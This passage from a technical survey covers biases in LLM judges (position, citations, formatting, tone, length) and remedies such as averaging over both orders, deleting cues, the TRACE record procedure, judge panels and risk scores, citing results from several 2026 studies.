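Suppose p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.3. The verdicts disagree, so the tie rule returns a tie, but the average is 0.6, so averaging picks A. If coming first adds 0.3 to an answer's probability and coming second subtracts 0.3, then 0.6 is the probability the judge would give A without any position effect. If the two effects differ in size, the average still contains some position bias.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tried this with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option and write no text. Averaging removed the models' position bias by construction, but changed their accuracy on 439 pairs by only −0.2 to +3.8 points, and only one gain was clearly above zero. Most of the models' errors evidently had little to do with order.

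### Deleting a cue, or asking the judge to ignore it

A prompt has to present the answers in some order, but it doesn't have to include their authors, dates, vote counts or earlier scores. A program can delete these details before the judge sees the answers, so they can't affect the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues tested Proof-Before-Preference with labels of this kind, and deleting the labels would have removed their effect without requiring the judge to write notes. The judge may still guess an author from the writing style, and deleting information is a mistake if it matters to the verdict, as a date can for a factual answer.

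Telling the judge to ignore the cue is a weaker remedy. Lukassen and colleagues told judges to disregard the order of the answers, yet all eight typed decision models showed position bias.

Strict instructions can also make a judge miss real differences. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, GPT-5.5 preferred an answer with added citations to one with the same content but without them 85.8% of the time on one dataset. Stricter instructions to ignore citations stopped this. The study then tested 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right result, but the one with citations left out or weakened a step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer only 71.5% of the time under a fairly strict instruction. GPT-5.5 chose it 2.0% of the time under the strictest instruction and called nearly all the other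 pairs ties.

A two-call procedure called TRACE avoided this loss. The first call rewrites both answers as records that omit the citations but keep details such as the final answer, the completeness of the evidence and any unsupported claims. The second call compares only these records. Judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

Unlike the locked records that Singh tested, TRACE worked. Its designers knew which difference mattered and made sure the record kept it, which is rarely possible with ordinary preference pairs. The first call also notes missing evidence, so it does part of the judging. TRACE uses 3.7 to 4.3 times as many tokens as a single call, compared with 3.3 times for Singh's evidence lock.

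### When the cue is part of the answer

A program can't simply delete an answer's length or tone. Zarei and colleagues controlled length while the summaries were being written. A program counted the words in each summary and, if the count was more than 10% off target, sent the model the difference and a request for another draft. Only 7% to 60% of first drafts met the target, depending on the model, but after revision all but 4 of the 800 summaries did. This method can't be used when the answers come from elsewhere, and repeated revision can change a summary's content.

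Formatting is easier to remove, but many judges are given formatted answers. Soumik gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Swapping the answers changed these scores by at most 0.06. Step-by-step reasoning reduced them from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A record therefore reduced the bias in these two judges more than swapping did, but stripping the formatting first would take less computation and remove the bias more completely.

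Tone is harder to handle. Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The median accuracy of the typed decision models fell from 99% to 42%. The median for five language-model judges from 2026 fell from 97% to 30%, even though they wrote a short explanation before each verdict. Some of the changed verdicts may be justified, because the original answers differed mainly in clarity, which the rewriting may have reduced.

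Separating the criteria did not stop tone from affecting verdicts on accuracy either. When the typed decision models judged six criteria individually, an emotional tone lowered an answer's probability of winning on accuracy by 0.25, almost as much as on helpfulness (0.26). A record that restated the content in neutral language, as TRACE does for citations, might work better, but these experiments did not test one.

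### Combining several judges

A panel sends the same pair to several judges and takes the majority verdict. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 84% of the time. If instead 15% of pairs mislead every judge, while each judge is still right 75% of the time overall, the majority of three is right about 82% of the time, and adding more judges can never raise this above 85%. A majority can correct an error that only one judge makes, but it can't correct a bias they all share, and their agreement makes the biased verdict look more convincing. If all the judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, each must also see the pair in both orders, which takes six calls for three judges.

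Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to identify which panel verdicts are likely to be wrong. On two benchmarks, five open models judged each pair of answers in both orders and with three wordings of the rubric, giving six conditions and 30 judgments per pair. The judge is told to pick the better answer under the standard wording, to reject any answer with a material error under the strict wording, and to check factual support and compliance with the instructions internally under the "evidence-first" wording. The judge replies with one letter in every condition, so the evidence check leaves no record and may not happen.

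The method estimates how strongly the panel prefers one answer and how far each condition usually shifts each judge, then calculates how much those shifts would change the judges' probabilities on this pair. A pair for which a small shift could change a verdict can therefore count as sensitive even if none of its verdicts changed. The final risk score combines this sensitivity with the panel's uncertainty and a measure of how poorly each judge's confidence fits the other judges' responses.

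The table compares the score with the best of four simpler uncertainty measures. AUROC is the chance that a wrong verdict gets a higher risk score than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Benchmark | All panel verdicts wrong (%) | Wrong in the safest half: new score (%) | Wrong in the safest half: best simpler measure (%) | AUROC: new score | AUROC: best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
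| LLMBar | 37.1 | 23.8 | 26.5 | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| LLMEval² | 21.0 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 0.632 | 0.603 |

The score is useful for choosing which verdicts a person should check, but nearly a quarter of the "safest" LLMBar verdicts were wrong. Its AUROC advantage is smaller than the variation between data splits, which had only 83 and 40 test pairs. The results also don't show how much the six conditions contributed to this advantage, because the score also narrowly beat the simpler measures on two other benchmarks where the conditions weren't changed.

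Agreement among the judges did not guarantee a trustworthy verdict. In one case from Chatbot Arena, all 17 judges chose the answer that the human had rejected. The sensitivity measure, which for Chatbot Arena was based only on swapping the answers, ranked this pair among the most sensitive.

### Judges that are consistent and still biased

Typed decision models can give repeatable verdicts that are still biased. Lukassen and colleagues measured bias as the share of verdicts that changed with a cue, minus the share that changed when they sent the identical prompt again. Six of the eight models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on a set of ordinary user questions. Yet every model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests, counting bias only when the cue had a clear effect on more than 5 verdicts in 100.

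Swapping the answers changed 8 to 24 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for these models, compared with at most 6 for the language-model judges from 2026. A false claim about majority opinion changed 6 verdicts per 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for two decision models built on it. This might be partly because the decision models write no explanation, but their training and output format also differ.

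The probability a judge gives its verdict partly predicts whether a cue will reverse it. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9. But adding an emotional tone to the better answer reversed about half of even the most confident verdicts.

These models are attractive because they are cheap. The median language-model judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much per judgment, so a typed decision model is still far cheaper even when it judges both orders. Running all 15,195 requests in the bias test cost between $0.26 and $3.11 per model in the main format.
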